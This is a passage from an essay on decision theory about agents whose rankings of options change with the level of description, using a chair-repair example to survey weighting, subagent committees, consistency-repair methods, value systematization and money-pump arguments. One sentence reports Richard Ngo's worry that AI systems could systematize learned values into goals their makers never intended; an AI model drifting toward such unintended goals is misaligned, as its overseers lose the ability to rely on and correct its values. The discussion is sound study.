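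The scores in the original table contain more information, and the agent could simply add them. The repaired chair then wins with 0.6 + 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.7. But the three levels use different scales, and the unit of each scale is arbitrary. The result changes easily if the agent weights or rescales the scores:

| Method | K: keep | R: repair | S: swap | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the scores | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | R |
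| Count Ann's liking twice | 1.9 | 1.9 | 2.4 | S |
| Count original wood twice | 2.5 | 2.3 | 1.6 | K |
| Rescale each level to run from 0 to 1, then add | 1.33 | 1.60 | 1.88 | S |

The repaired chair's lead is fragile. Raising the weight on Ann's liking by about 17 per cent produces a tie with the new chair, and any further increase puts the new chair ahead.

Rescaling every level to run from 0 to 1 makes the result depend on which options are on the list, although it looks fairer because it gives each level the same distance between its best and worst options. Suppose someone suggests burning the chair, which scores 0 for original wood, 0 for sturdiness and −1 for Ann's liking. This makes the range of Ann's scores much wider, so rescaling shrinks the differences between her scores for the other three options. The totals become 1.89 for K, 2.27 for R, 1.89 for S and 0 for burning. Adding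 burning changes the winner from the new chair to the repaired one, even though burning is not the best option at any level.

The agent could find proper weights by asking how much sturdiness it would give up to please Ann a little more. If it has a settled answer, it is making an ordinary trade-off. An agent with three opposed verdicts doesn't yet have a settled answer, and it can't get one from any of the levels, because each level's scale covers only that level's values.

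Steiner suggests a more cautious rule for cases where models disagree sharply, which is to give more weight to the pessimistic ratings. Suppose an agent has ten models of your taste in food. Nine rate a strange meal at 2 out of 10, and the last rates it at 1,000 out of 10. The average is 101.8, so an agent that averages will serve you the meal. Averaging would be the right way to handle uncertainty about which model was true, but Steiner thinks there is no true model. The aim is to stay in situations where reasonable models of a person roughly agree.

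This advice is sensible for strange meals but less helpful for Ann's chair. An extremely pessimistic agent would judge each chair by its lowest score and choose to repair, since the lowest scores are 0.1 for K, 0.2 for R and 0 for S. If it rescaled each level first, every chair's lowest score would be 0 and all three would tie. The agent also can't retreat to a familiar situation, because all three chairs are familiar.

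### Requiring every level to agree

The rankings can be combined without a common scale by making a change only if no level ranks it as a loss. *Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) studies committees that work this way. In a two-person committee, one member wants pepperoni on a pizza and the other wants mushrooms. The committee will trade a plain pizza for one with either topping, and either of those for one with both. But it won't trade a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, or the reverse, because one member would veto it.

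The committee's preferences are incomplete, meaning it leaves some pairs unranked without treating them as equally good. It keeps whichever of the two toppings it has, even when trading for the other is free, whereas it would make the trade if it were indifferent between them.

Wentworth argues that a committee that decides by unanimity can represent any preferences without cycles over a finite set of options. Each member has a utility function, and the committee prefers one option to another when every member does. The minimum number of members is the preferences' order dimension, a measure of how far they depart from a single ranking. An ordinary complete ranking needs one member, while the pizza example needs two.

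If the three levels form such a committee, at least one level vetoes each of the six possible changes among Ann's chairs, so the agent keeps whichever chair it already has. For example, going from K to R loses original wood, and going from S to K loses sturdiness. An observer who saw only these refusals couldn't tell that three levels were involved, because two members with the rankings K-R-S and S-R-K would refuse the same changes.

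Wentworth also uses committees to explain preferences that depend on history. Someone might prefer New York to Boston after coming from Washington, but Boston to New York after coming from Philadelphia. If we count "New York, from Washington" and "New York, from Philadelphia" as different states, the preferences no longer conflict. This resembles Broome's method of dividing outcomes, except that Wentworth doesn't ask whether the difference is worth caring about. The person can't move directly from one version of New York to the other, so the two remain unranked. Wentworth thinks that people's behaviour often depends on history in this way, and that a committee may describe them better than a single utility function.

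Requiring unanimity makes the outcome depend heavily on the agent's starting point. If a delivery company left the new chair in Ann's room by mistake, the committee would keep it, even though it would never have agreed to fetch it. That may be reasonable when changes are burdensome or hard to undo, but otherwise the starting point is a poor reason to keep the chair, because it has nothing to do with wood, sturdiness or Ann.

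### The gains from a contract

A colleague later persuaded Wentworth that these committees can do better. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that the members gain by agreeing in advance to give up some of their vetoes. In their example, John and David share a pizza and give the toppings these utilities:

| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
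| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they disagree about how anchovy compares with either. So John vetoes any change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any change from anchovy to pepperoni. If each gave up his veto, they could switch from mushroom to anchovy and then to pepperoni.

An example with invented numbers illustrates the gain. Suppose the two friends are equally likely to start with mushroom or anchovy, and have one chance to trade mushroom for anchovy or anchovy for pepperoni. With the vetoes, they end up with mushroom half the time and anchovy half the time, which is worth an average of 2 to David and 1.5 to John. Without the vetoes, they still end up with anchovy half the time, but pepperoni replaces mushroom the other half, which raises the averages to 2.5 for David and 2 for John.

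The contract sometimes has to involve chance. If the friends start with anchovy three-quarters of the time, giving up both vetoes lowers David's average from 2.5 to 2.25, because he loses anchovy too often. So John gives up his veto completely, but David has only a one-third probability of giving up his. Anchovy then remains at three-quarters, pepperoni replaces mushroom in the other quarter, and both friends gain 0.25.

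Wentworth and Lorell claim that a committee can make a gain of this kind whenever it prefers one option to another and leaves a third unranked against both. They show that if there is no such trio, the options fall into groups, with no preferences inside a group and a clear order between groups. The committee then acts as if it had a utility function. They conclude that committees will tend to make agreements until they act this way.

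Ann's three original chairs contain no such trio, because the levels don't agree about any pair. The argument therefore gives the agent no reason to change, and all three chairs belong in one group. The agent would have a reason if a better carpenter offered a neater repair (N), with the same wood and sturdiness as R but a score of 0.3 for Ann's liking. No level ranks N below R, and K is unranked against both. While still planning, the agent could sometimes allow a change of plan from R to K and sometimes from K to N. It could set the probabilities so that K stays as likely as before and N sometimes replaces R. But this doesn't help the agent choose between N, K and S.

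Wentworth and Lorell call their argument intuitive rather than fully rigorous. It assumes that the members are short-sighted when they trade but far-sighted when they sign the contract, though Wentworth and Lorell suggest that a designer or evolution might sign it instead. A far-sighted member might also accept a mushroom pizza it disliked in order to trade it later for something better, so the argument would have to include each option's value for future trades. The members must have the same beliefs about which trades they will encounter. Levels of description may not meet this condition, because a rough model of a cracked joint and a detailed one can give different odds that the joint will hold.

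Steiner is also wary of treating models as little agents. When a commenter asks whether conflicting models are much the same as conflicting parts of a mind, Steiner points out that a thermostat also has many descriptions, and they don't negotiate with one another. Someone torn between saving lives and not killing also wouldn't settle the matter by pulling a lever one way part of the time and the other way the rest. This objection matters less if the agent itself makes the agreement, as a policy for its own choices. But the agent would then need a reason to prefer one policy to another, and bargaining among the levels couldn't provide one.

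Whether anyone can exploit an agent's incomplete preferences depends on how the agent chooses over a series of trades. The contract argument is narrower: the agent may be wasting chances to get something every level prefers.

### The nearest consistent ranking

The agent could look for the consistent ranking closest to the preferences it already has, instead of choosing weights or vetoes. niplav's *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences* works out how to do this. The title refers to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who gave conditions under which a utility function can represent an agent's preferences over lotteries.

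For options without risk, niplav draws preferences as a graph, with a point for each option and an arrow from each option to those it beats. A consistent graph has exactly one arrow between every pair of options and no cycles. niplav considers two main ways to reach one:

1. Make the fewest possible changes, where adding or removing one arrow counts as one change. niplav proves that this is the same as removing the smallest set of arrows that breaks every cycle and then filling the gaps in every way that gives a complete ranking.
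2. Use HodgeRank, a method that gives each option a number so that the differences between the numbers fit the arrows as closely as possible. The options then go in order of their numbers.

The majority preferences about Ann's chair form a cycle of three arrows, K to R to S and back to K. To break the cycle with the fewest changes, the agent must reverse one arrow. Reversing S-to-K gives K-R-S, reversing K-to-R gives R-S-K, and reversing R-to-S gives S-K-R. These are the rankings of the molecular, object and agent levels, so the method leaves the agent with the same disagreement it started with.

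HodgeRank gives one answer, a three-way tie. Each arrow requires its first option to have a higher number than its second, but the arrows form a cycle, so no numbers can satisfy them all, and the best compromise is to give all three chairs the same number. If the agent starts from unanimity instead, its graph has no arrows, and all six possible rankings are equally close.

Such failures are common. Over all possible graphs with three options, including graphs that rank an option above itself, niplav finds an average of about 2.6 equally close rankings. With five options, the average is 9.4, and fewer than 10 per cent of the graphs have a single closest ranking. Finding the closest ranking is also NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast on all large cases. HodgeRank is much faster but leaves ties more often.

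In a shorter summary of the study, niplav (2023) compares the methods on seven criteria and reports that two of the criteria are incompatible. The criteria include leaving consistent preferences unchanged, running quickly, and returning a manageable number of rankings. Another is that if the agent has consistent preferences about some of its options, at least one of the final rankings should keep them.

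Keeping these preferences can conflict with returning few rankings, as copies of Ann's problem show. Suppose there are ten groups of three options, with a cycle inside each group and every option in an earlier group preferred to every option in a later one. Each largest consistent set contains two options from each group, so there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 such sets. But any single ranking agrees with at most two of the three preferences in each cycle, so it can preserve at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 of the sets. The agent therefore needs at least 58 rankings to preserve them all. With a hundred groups, it needs more than 10¹⁷.

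A reader of *Turning Some Inconsistent Preferences into Consistent Ones*, an earlier draft of niplav's study, suggested using people's meta-preferences to guide the changes. One proposal was to weight removing an arrow 1.5 times as heavily as adding one. This wouldn't decide between the three solutions in Ann's case, because each removes one arrow and adds one. Penalizing the reversal of particular preferences more heavily could, but someone would have to decide which preferences deserve more protection.

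Preferences over lotteries are harder to make consistent. niplav first adds weights to the arrows to represent strength of preference, and HodgeRank can resolve the resulting graphs. But weighted graphs can't express some inconsistencies that people commonly show when they choose between gambles. Arbitrary relations between lotteries can express them, but niplav found no method for making such relations consistent.

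niplav also connects the problem to ontological crises, because a change of model can make consistent preferences inconsistent. Suppose an astronomer would rather photograph the evening star than Mars, and Mars than the morning star. She then learns that the evening star and the morning star are both Venus. Carried over to the new model, her preferences put Venus above Mars and Mars above Venus. niplav proposes using the methods for resolving inconsistency to update a utility function when the set of objects changes. In this case, though, removing either arrow is an equally small change, so the astronomer still has to ask what she liked about each star.

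### Replacing old values with simpler ones

She might decide that what she really likes is photographing the brightest thing in the sky. Richard Ngo's *Value systematization* (2023) studies changes of this kind. He defines value systematization as learning to represent old values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. His clearest example is utilitarianism, which replaces many separate moral intuitions with a concern for total welfare. His main worry is that AI systems could do the same with the values they learn in training and arrive at goals their makers never intended.

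In Ngo's account, the agent balances simplicity against conservatism, meaning a preference for keeping its existing values and goals. Simplicity depends on the concepts the agent uses to predict the world. A mind with a multi-level model has concepts at many scales, so its simplest values need not be about molecules. Ngo thinks that "maximizing human flourishing" might be fairly simple even for a mind far more intelligent than ours.

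The process can discard a level instead of combining it with the others. Ngo points out that once an agent has brought most of its values under one broad value, any value left outside it looks unusually complex and becomes a candidate for removal. If the agent came to see both sturdiness and Ann's liking as parts of her wellbeing, it might then drop its concern for the original molecules.

A commenter on the post objects that an agent with values X, Y and Z has no reason to start caring about some W that summarises them. The commenter thinks systematization is mostly translating values to a higher level, by what amounts to Jeffrey's averaging. Someone who loves Alice and Bob and is planning on the scale of countries may find it convenient to aim at a healthy economy. But the economy matters to them only because of Alice and Bob, and an ideal agent would never forget this. The commenter suggests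 that people do forget, so a convenient stand-in can become a value of its own.

Ngo agrees that translated values can remain mere means, but he thinks higher-level concepts often change the lower-level ones. Before Darwin, people had a vague idea that organisms fitted their environments. The theory of evolution did more than summarise this idea; it also showed that the idea had never been clear. Likewise, someone with two moral rules may have no procedure for deciding what to do when they conflict, and a broader value can supply one. Someone who keeps only the old values will still have no way to decide in some situations.

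The commenter replies that people with conflicting rules do choose in the end, and models them as adding two utility functions, *u*₁ + *u*₂. Ngo answers that this only hides the gap. The sum depends on how strongly each function represents its rule, and small differences in those strengths can decide exactly the cases where the rules clash. The scores for Ann's chair support him. The agent can always calculate a total, but that gives no reason to treat one unit of sturdiness as equal to one unit of Ann's liking.

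In another example, the commenter imagines an agent that wants a certain gear to turn once a minute, and argues that learning what the gear does in the larger machine gives the agent no reason to want anything different. Ngo replies that the agent might come to care about whichever gear drives the piston, and would then accept a replacement. If the gear repaired itself by exchanging atoms, "this particular gear" would become hard to define, while "the gear that drives the piston" would stay simple. The commenter regards the change in what the agent cares about as the agent discovering what it had valued all along. Since the simplest set of values is to have none, the commenter also doubts that most agents want simplicity enough to override things they care about.

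They disagree partly because they describe different agents. Averaging works when the agent has one clear utility function at a low level and only needs a convenient version of it higher up. Ngo mainly describes agents whose values are vague or incomplete. The agent choosing Ann's chair fits neither description well, because it has a clear value at every level and none is just a convenient version of another. Averaging doesn't determine which level it should start from, and it doesn't need a broader value to clarify the ones it has.

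Another commenter suggests that an agent can settle conflicts without a broader value by learning exceptions, such as "in this situation, this rule wins over that one". Strong chess players similarly learn when the usual values of the pieces don't apply. Ann could decide that safety comes first for chairs people sit in and family history for chairs they only look at. She would then have a usable policy and keep both values, but she would still have to judge each new kind of case.

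A broader value might save her that effort, but she would have more than one to choose from. "What is good for Ann" and "taking care of what her family left her" are both simple and could explain why she cared about the chair's wood and sturdiness. The first might lead her to buy the new chair, and the second to keep the old one.

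## Whether an agent that switches levels can be exploited

An agent whose preferences change with the level of description seems easy to exploit, because a dealer can choose the level when describing a trade. The dealer could then use a money pump, a series of trades that the agent finds acceptable one by one but that returns it to its starting point with less money. Some philosophers think money pumps show that certain preferences are irrational, while others think the agent can avoid exploitation without changing its preferences.

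### Two pumps

Suppose the agent choosing Ann's chair judges every offer at the level of description the dealer uses. The dealer sells vouchers for the three chairs, so nobody cuts wood until the trading stops. The agent also values money, and £1 is worth a little less than 0.1 on each of its three scales. The agent starts with a voucher for the old chair (K).

1. The dealer offers the new chair (S) in exchange for K and £1, and describes how much Ann would like it. Her liking would rise from 0.4 to 0.8, so the agent pays.
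2. The dealer offers the repaired chair (R) in exchange for S and £1, and talks about sturdiness. This would rise from 0.8 to 0.9, so the agent pays again.
3. The dealer offers K in exchange for R and £1, and talks about the original wood. Its share would rise from 0.6 to 1.0, so the agent pays a third time.

The agent has its old voucher back and is £3 poorer, and the dealer can start again.

Money pumps usually exploit agents whose preferences form a cycle. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) describes a new professor who prefers contract A to B, B to C and C to A, and who keeps bribing the dean to exchange one for another. Ann's agent has no cycle at any one level, but the dealer creates one by switching levels. This makes the agent easier to exploit than the professor, because the dealer needs only two chairs. The dealer sells it R by talking about sturdiness, then sells K back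 to it by talking about wood.

Gustafsson defines preference so that nobody can prefer K to R and R to K at once. His results therefore don't apply automatically to an agent that switches levels. Such an agent either has two opposed preferences about the same chairs or changes its preference whenever the dealer speaks.

A second kind of pump needs only one option. The agent values the cholesterol drug at 4 when it thinks about HDL and LDL, and at −2 when it thinks about total cholesterol. It values no treatment at 0. If these numbers are amounts of money, a dealer can explain the drug's effects on HDL and LDL and sell it for 4. The dealer then mentions that the drug raises total cholesterol and charges 2 to take it back. The agent ends up untreated, as it was before, but has lost 6, the difference between its two values for the drug.

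### Divided minds

Armendt (1993), in *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory*, argues that it doesn't matter that few agents will ever meet such a dealer. His subject is Dutch books, sets of bets that guarantee a loss to anyone whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability, and he builds on Ramsey's remark about choices that depend on the form of the offer. In Armendt's view, the fault is to give the same thing two different values at the same time when both values guide choices. He calls this "divided-mind inconsistency". The guaranteed loss only illustrates the fault, which is there even if no cunning bettor exists to exploit it.

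The agent considering the drug has this fault before anyone offers it a trade. Armendt doesn't conclude that such an agent is crazy, since the inconsistency may be minor or the situation complicated, and a large enough reward could outweigh the importance of avoiding it. He thinks the rule against inconsistency stands on its own, rather than resting on the advice to pursue one's goals effectively, and that it is hard to find anything more basic to support it.

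If the loss only illustrates that the agent values one option in two ways, it gives Bermúdez no further reason to change his mind, because he already accepts that his agents do this and denies that it is always a fault. To persuade him, the loss itself would have to count against the agent's values, and whether it does depends on whether the agent could have avoided the loss while keeping those values.

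Armendt also explains why the dealer must buy and sell the same thing. He imagines having $2 and wanting a $6 cab ride home, though he could take the bus for $1. He might risk $1 to win $6 if a die shows a five, or make the same bet on a six, but refuse to make both bets, because losing both would mean walking. This isn't inconsistent, since two things together can be worth less than the sum of their separate values. The drug pump avoids this difficulty because the value of 4 is for the whole drug, worked out from its possible effects, and is not the sum of separate prices for those effects.

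An agent that switches levels can have two values at once, even if it acts on only one at a time. Armendt treats values as dispositions to choose, and an agent can have a disposition it isn't using. So if the agent would now pay 4 for the drug under one description, and would now pay 2 to avoid it under the other, it has both values now. It might claim that it only had one value and then another, which Armendt calls "change-of-mind inconsistency" and distinguishes from a divided mind, but it would be wrong in this case.

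The drug pump is also open to an objection about timing. The philosopher Isaac Levi accepts arguments from exploitation only when they concern a single time, a view that Rabinowicz disputes in *Levi on Money Pumps and Diachronic Dutch-Book Arguments* (2006). If the dealer makes both offers together, the agent can see that accepting both would cost it 6 and leave it untreated. If the dealer makes them one after the other, Levi would reject the argument because it no longer concerns a single time.

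### What the dealer relies on

Both pumps rely on four assumptions:

1. The agent knows that the different descriptions fit the same option.
2. The dealer can keep making offers.
3. The agent neither looks ahead nor lets its past choices affect later ones.
4. The dealer controls the wording.

In exploitation arguments, as Rabinowicz (2014) explains in *Safeguards of a disunified mind*, the bookie knows no more than the agent. This condition is needed to make the loss a sign of irrationality, because a patient who doesn't realise that the two descriptions fit one drug may lose money through ignorance alone. Gustafsson goes further and requires the agent to know in advance every offer it will face.

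The agent could deny that it has returned to its starting point by counting "the old chair, when I could have kept it for nothing" as a different outcome. Gustafsson answers with a rule close to Broome's, and thinks it is irrational to mind being money-pumped for its own sake. When the agent pays to get the chair back, it has already lost the chance to keep it for nothing.

Gustafsson's argument requires only that repeated offers be possible, not that they be likely. He holds that whether someone's preferences are rational can't depend on luck, so preferences that force an irrational choice in some possible situation are irrational in every situation. This reasoning suits an argument about what rationality requires, but it doesn't show that an agent would gain by changing its values, since consistency takes effort and the dealer may never appear. Gustafsson says he isn't arguing about usefulness.

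Critics have also objected that an endless series of offers can make sensible people lose money. Suppose a dealer makes infinitely many offers of more money. Accepting each one seems right, but anyone who accepts them all must return the winnings and pay a penalty. Gustafsson replies that rationality can't require accepting them all. If it did, someone who looked ahead would see that accepting the first offer led to the penalty, and would refuse it.

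The assumption about wording matters most for an agent that switches levels. The dealer can exploit it without being cunning. Suppose only K and R are available, each swap costs £1, and on any day the dealer is equally likely to talk about wood or sturdiness. The agent will swap whenever the subject differs from the day before, so it pays 50p a day on average.

The agent could protect itself by restating every offer in all three vocabularies before answering. It would then see that exchanging K for S gains sturdiness and Ann's liking but loses all the original wood, whatever the dealer chose to mention. To decide, it could use the same level every time, combine the three levels into a single ranking, or leave some pairs of chairs unranked.

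The simplest of these is to use the same level every time, and any level will do. Each of the three levels ranks the chairs without a cycle, so an agent that cares only about molecules is as safe from this dealer as one that cares only about Ann. The money pump therefore supports the view that a ranking should stay the same when the options are redescribed, but it does not support the view that natural abstractions, or anything else, pick out the right level.

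### Looking ahead

In the forum question *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, a reader of Gustafsson asks why the victim should treat each choice as its last. Foresight defeats the first chair pump. The agent can predict that it will buy K back at the third offer. So when the dealer makes the second offer and talks about sturdiness, the agent will refuse, because accepting would mean ending with K, at 0.1, instead of keeping S, at 0.8. Knowing this, it buys S at the first offer and stops, having paid £1 for a chair that Ann likes better.

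A dealer who talked about wood at the second offer could get the agent to K. But in that case the agent would refuse the first offer, because having K for nothing is better at every level than having it for £3.

Gustafsson has a pump that works against foresight. The dealer asks for money at the beginning and makes each later offer only if the agent refuses the one before. Accepting any offer ends the trading. Ann's chairs fit this arrangement if the dealer chooses the subjects in the right order:

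| Offer | Subject | Result of accepting | Expected result of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Keep K and pay £1 | Original wood | K, £1 poorer | R |
| 2. Exchange K for R | Sturdiness | R | S |
| 3. Exchange K for S | Ann's liking | S | K |

The agent uses backward induction, starting from the last row. At offer 3 it would take S, because Ann likes it better than K. At offer 2 it would therefore be choosing between R and S, and would take R because it is sturdier. At offer 1 it is choosing between R and K less £1, and it pays the £1 to save the wood. It could have kept K without paying by refusing all three offers.

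One objection to backward induction is that someone who has just made an irrational choice has little reason to trust their own later choices. Gustafsson designed this pump to avoid that problem. Accepting the first offer ends the trading, so he only has to assume that the agent stays rational, and expects to, as long as it hasn't yet chosen irrationally. With a longer series of offers, he can make the initial payment more than a million dollars, provided small changes in money don't alter the agent's preferences.

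An agent that switches levels will pay even if the dealer leaves out the third offer. When it is thinking about wood, it knows that it will accept the repair once the dealer mentions sturdiness, and it pays £1 to prevent this. A dieter might likewise pay a friend to hide the biscuits. That seems sensible, and Gustafsson agrees that paying at the start is rational given the victim's preferences. He objects to the preferences themselves, because they keep the victim from getting the free option. In the agent's case, the fault lies in its habit of treating its preference under each description as final.

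### Sticking to a plan

The agent could plan to refuse every offer and then stick to that plan. Rabinowicz (2000), in *Money Pump with Foresight*, accepts that nobody can exploit such a resolute chooser, but denies that rationality requires resoluteness. He suggests that rationality applies to actions one at a time. He also questions whether anyone who can be exploited must be irrational.

Gustafsson examines six versions of resolute choice and rejects them all as answers to money-pump arguments. His objections can be applied to the moment when the dealer mentions sturdiness and the agent, which had planned to keep K, finds that it prefers R.

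The agent could refuse R while still preferring it, but Gustafsson thinks it irrational to choose against one's own overall preference. It could instead let the plan change its preference. It would then keep its money but concede that its old preferences were at fault. As Gustafsson puts it, "the defeat of money pumps is a victory for money-pump arguments". Or adopting the plan could make the agent unable to accept R. Gustafsson finds it implausible that people can bind themselves this way, and adds that such a plan, if available, would be an extra option that could carry its own price.

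Two further versions give the agent a desire to stick to its plans, either as a preference about its preferences or as part of the outcomes it values. Gustafsson asks why the agent should care about a past decision once the reasons for it are gone. In the last version, the agent follows its plan unless it prefers not to. This doesn't help here, because the agent prefers R when it thinks about sturdiness.

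The objection to choosing against one's preference is weaker for an agent that switches levels. Gustafsson assumes that an agent has a single overall preference when it chooses, but this agent has another overall verdict, in favour of K, which it would act on if someone mentioned Ann's grandmother. When it refuses R, it may be choosing which verdict to follow. If it uses its plan to make that choice, it will have one ranking throughout the trading. Bermúdez could accept this, because the agent might use another frame for its next decision. But he would have to give up the idea that each new description may reopen the current decision.

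### Remembering what was given up

An agent that consults all three levels and treats none as final may have no preference between any two of the chairs. Its preferences are then incomplete, and a small payment may not make it prefer one chair to another. *There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023) gives the example of someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and who may still be unable to choose if the egg comes with a dollar. Someone indifferent between the two would take the egg and the dollar. Ann's agent has the same kind of incomplete preferences if it has no preference between K and R even when K costs £1.

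The agent can still lose money. Suppose it holds K, and the dealer offers to swap it for R and then offers K back for £1. Neither trade goes against the agent's preferences, so it may accept both. To prevent this, Thornley proposes that the agent never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. Having given up K, the agent will then refuse K minus £1 and keep R.

The rule never makes the agent act against its preferences, provided they are transitive (if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it prefers X to Z), it knows the offers in advance and it reasons backwards from the last choice. Suppose the agent gives up K for a choice between X and Y, and the rule forbids X because X is worse than K. The rule could make the agent act against its preferences only if Y were worse than X, and therefore also worse than K. But then the agent would have foreseen that both options were worse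 than K and kept K.

Gustafsson has a more elaborate pump for incomplete preferences. The dealer makes four offers, each only if the agent has refused the one before, and accepting any of them ends the trading:

1. Keep K and pay £1.
2. Keep K and pay £2.
3. Exchange K for R.
4. Exchange K for R and pay £1.

Suppose the agent has no preference between the two chairs even with these payments. At offer 4 it might accept or refuse. At offer 3 it should therefore take R, since refusing could leave it with R less £1 and can't lead to anything it prefers to R. At offer 2 it might pay £2 or go on to R. So at offer 1 it should pay £1, since refusing could lead to paying £2 and can't lead to anything it prefers to K less £1.

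The agent would keep K for nothing if it refused all four offers, but it can't rely on itself to do so. Under Thornley's rule, an agent that has refused to pay £1 for K won't pay £2, and an agent that has refused R won't take R less £1. It can therefore safely refuse the first offer and finish with K or R at no cost.

The rule's drawback is that it makes present choices depend on past options. If two agents have identical preferences and both hold R, the rule may let one buy K for £1 but forbid the other from doing so because it once had K for nothing. Gustafsson assumes that only the options still open should matter, and he sees nothing irrational in abandoning a plan for something one likes no less. Thornley asks instead whether advanced AI systems will have complete preferences, and a system can follow his rule whether or not rationality requires it. He adds that the theorems usually cited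 to show that such systems must maximise expected utility or suffer avoidable losses don't prove this, and that money-pump arguments need further assumptions, which may be false.

The agent must also remember everything it has turned down, and the rule can forbid all its options if it doesn't know the offers in advance. Suppose it gives up K for R and the carpenter then goes out of business. If its only choices are now K less £1 and K less £2, the rule forbids both.

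In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) develops a related rule for choosing between whole plans. The agent excludes any plan that is worse than another available plan and may choose any of the rest. Petersen proves that such an agent neither accepts sure losses nor misses sure gains, and extends the result to many cases with uncertain outcomes.

This partly answers the argument that incomplete preferences waste opportunities. Suppose the agent holds R and can exchange it for K, then K for N, the neater repair. A committee of levels that vetoes any loss would keep R. Petersen's agent sees that a plan ending with N is better than keeping R, so it makes the first exchange. It may then keep K or exchange it for N, and it still has no preference between them.

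*Why Not Subagents?* suggests that members of a committee whose values change over time should commit to a policy, and Petersen's agent also chooses a policy. A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* therefore objects that the rule only completes the agent's preferences at the start, since the agent acts as if they were complete after its first choice. Petersen compares the agent to a mule that can't rank hay against water. Once the mule starts walking, an observer can predict which it will reach, but it could just as well have picked the other.

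An agent with no privileged level of description doesn't have to fully combine its rankings to avoid exploitation. It can leave the chairs unranked, pick one, and remember what it gave up. This approach also fits the milder view that descriptions give an agent real but unresolved reasons. However, it doesn't determine which chair Ann should choose.

### Changing levels without a dealer

An agent can also lose by changing levels when nobody is trying to exploit it. Suppose it thinks about HDL and LDL when it has plenty of computing time, but only about total cholesterol when it is busy. It must go through a week of tests before taking the drug, which is as bad as losing 1. After the tests, it decides whether to take the drug.

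| Course of action | Value by HDL and LDL | Value by total cholesterol |
|---|---|---|
| Never start | 0 | 0 |
| Have the tests, then stop | −1 | −1 |
| Have the tests and take the drug | 3 | −3 |

The agent has time to spare at first, so it expects a total of 3 and starts the tests. A week later it is busy and values the drug at −2 and stopping at 0, so it stops. It has lost 1 by either way of thinking, and it will lose another 1 each time it repeats the cycle. It hasn't learned anything that would justify stopping. If the tests had shown the drug was more likely to raise LDL, stopping might have been wise.

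Petersen uses standard terms for three ways of planning, including naive and sophisticated planning. A naive planner picks the plan that looks best now, without considering whether it will follow through. A sophisticated planner predicts its later choices. If the agent has a probability *p* of being busy after the tests, it will take the drug with probability 1 − *p*. Judged by HDL and LDL, starting is then worth −1 + 4(1 − *p*) = 3 − 4*p*.

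When *p* is 0.5, starting is worth 1, so the agent starts, and half the time the tests are wasted. When *p* is 0.8, starting is worth −0.2, so the agent forgoes a treatment that it values at 3 overall. A resolute planner would start and take the drug regardless. The sophisticated planner could get the same result at *p* = 0.5 by reserving computing time for the later decision, and it would give up as much as 2 in value to do so. Like the agent that pays £1 to stop the trading, it would accept a loss to keep a later change of level from undoing its plan.

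An easier remedy is for the agent to record the value it reached when it had time to think. If the score of −2 for total cholesterol was only a rough guess at the value of 4, the agent can use the stored 4 when it is busy. This is a practical reason to require one ranking under every description, even if no dealer is there to exploit the agent.

Storing one value is less satisfactory when neither level approximates the other. Suppose the agent thinks about sturdiness on Monday and starts repairing Ann's chair, then thinks about original wood on Tuesday and stops. The half-repaired chair has 0.8 of its original wood, a sturdiness of 0 and a score of 0.1 for how much Ann likes it, so it is worse than the old chair at every level. Storing Monday's value would get the repair finished, but only because the agent happened to think about sturdiness first.

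The agent could instead store the values from all three levels and rule out any plan that is worse than another at every level. It would then either leave the chair alone or finish the repair, without having to decide which is better. Petersen's rule works much the same way, but his guarantee assumes that the agent's preferences stay the same as it carries out the plan. To meet that condition, the agent must have access to all three sets of values even when it has time to think at only one level.

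Natural abstractions keep a plan stable only when the agent values the same quantity at both levels. An agent that plans to keep a room at 20 °C can think about molecules one day and thermometers the next without changing its plan. But an agent that kept switching between valuing sturdiness and valuing original wood could leave Ann with a half-finished repair, even if both quantities were natural abstractions.

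## Whether people and language models rank options differently by level

An agent that switches between valuing sturdiness and valuing original wood may exist only in philosophers' examples. To find out whether people or language models behave this way, an experimenter has to make a description more detailed or more abstract without changing the facts, and check whether the ranking of the options changes. This is hard because a more detailed description usually has more words and draws attention to different things, and it often adds information.

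### Dividing a prize in two

Lotteries allow some of the cleanest tests because the experimenter can state every relevant fact exactly. Suppose 90 of the 100 tickets in a lottery win £100. Colouring half the winning tickets blue and half green doesn't change anyone's chance of winning, and an agent that follows Jeffrey's rule will value the lottery the same either way.

Starmer and Sugden (1993), in *Testing for juxtaposition and event splitting effects*, studied people who seem to break this rule. In an event-splitting effect, the weight someone gives to a prize depends on how many states of the world it occurs in, as well as on their combined probability. An invented example shows how this could reverse a preference. Suppose a lottery gives a 90% chance of £100, and a person weights each line of its description halfway between the line's probability and an equal share. With two lines, "win"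 and "lose", winning gets a weight of (0.9 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.7, so the person values the lottery at £70. With three lines, "blue wins", "green wins" and "lose", each winning line gets (0.45 + 0.33) / 2 = 0.39, and the value rises to about £78. If offered £75 for certain instead, this person would turn down the lottery when it is described in two lines but choose it when it is described in three.

Starmer and Sugden were testing regret theory, which holds that people compare the prize they get with the one they would have got by choosing differently. If so, people's choices should depend on which prizes fall in the same state. Earlier experiments seemed to confirm this, but they hadn't controlled for event-splitting. When Starmer and Sugden tested for the effects of regret and event-splitting independently, their results suggested that event-splitting largely explained the earlier findings.

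This changes little except the level of description, since the prizes and their total probabilities stay the same. Attention may still play a part, because a divided prize appears more than once. The psychologist Michael Birnbaum later found that splitting can affect even easy choices. In his tests, many people chose a gamble that was never more likely than the alternative to pay at least a given amount, and was less likely to for some amounts. Most stopped making this mistake when he divided both gambles into matching lines, although this also makes the gambles easier to compare.

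Choosing the worse gamble does not seem to express any value, so these experiments support the view that such inconsistency is an error more than they support Bermúdez's defence of it. They also suggest that people can make this error in how they weigh probabilities, even if they value money the same way throughout.

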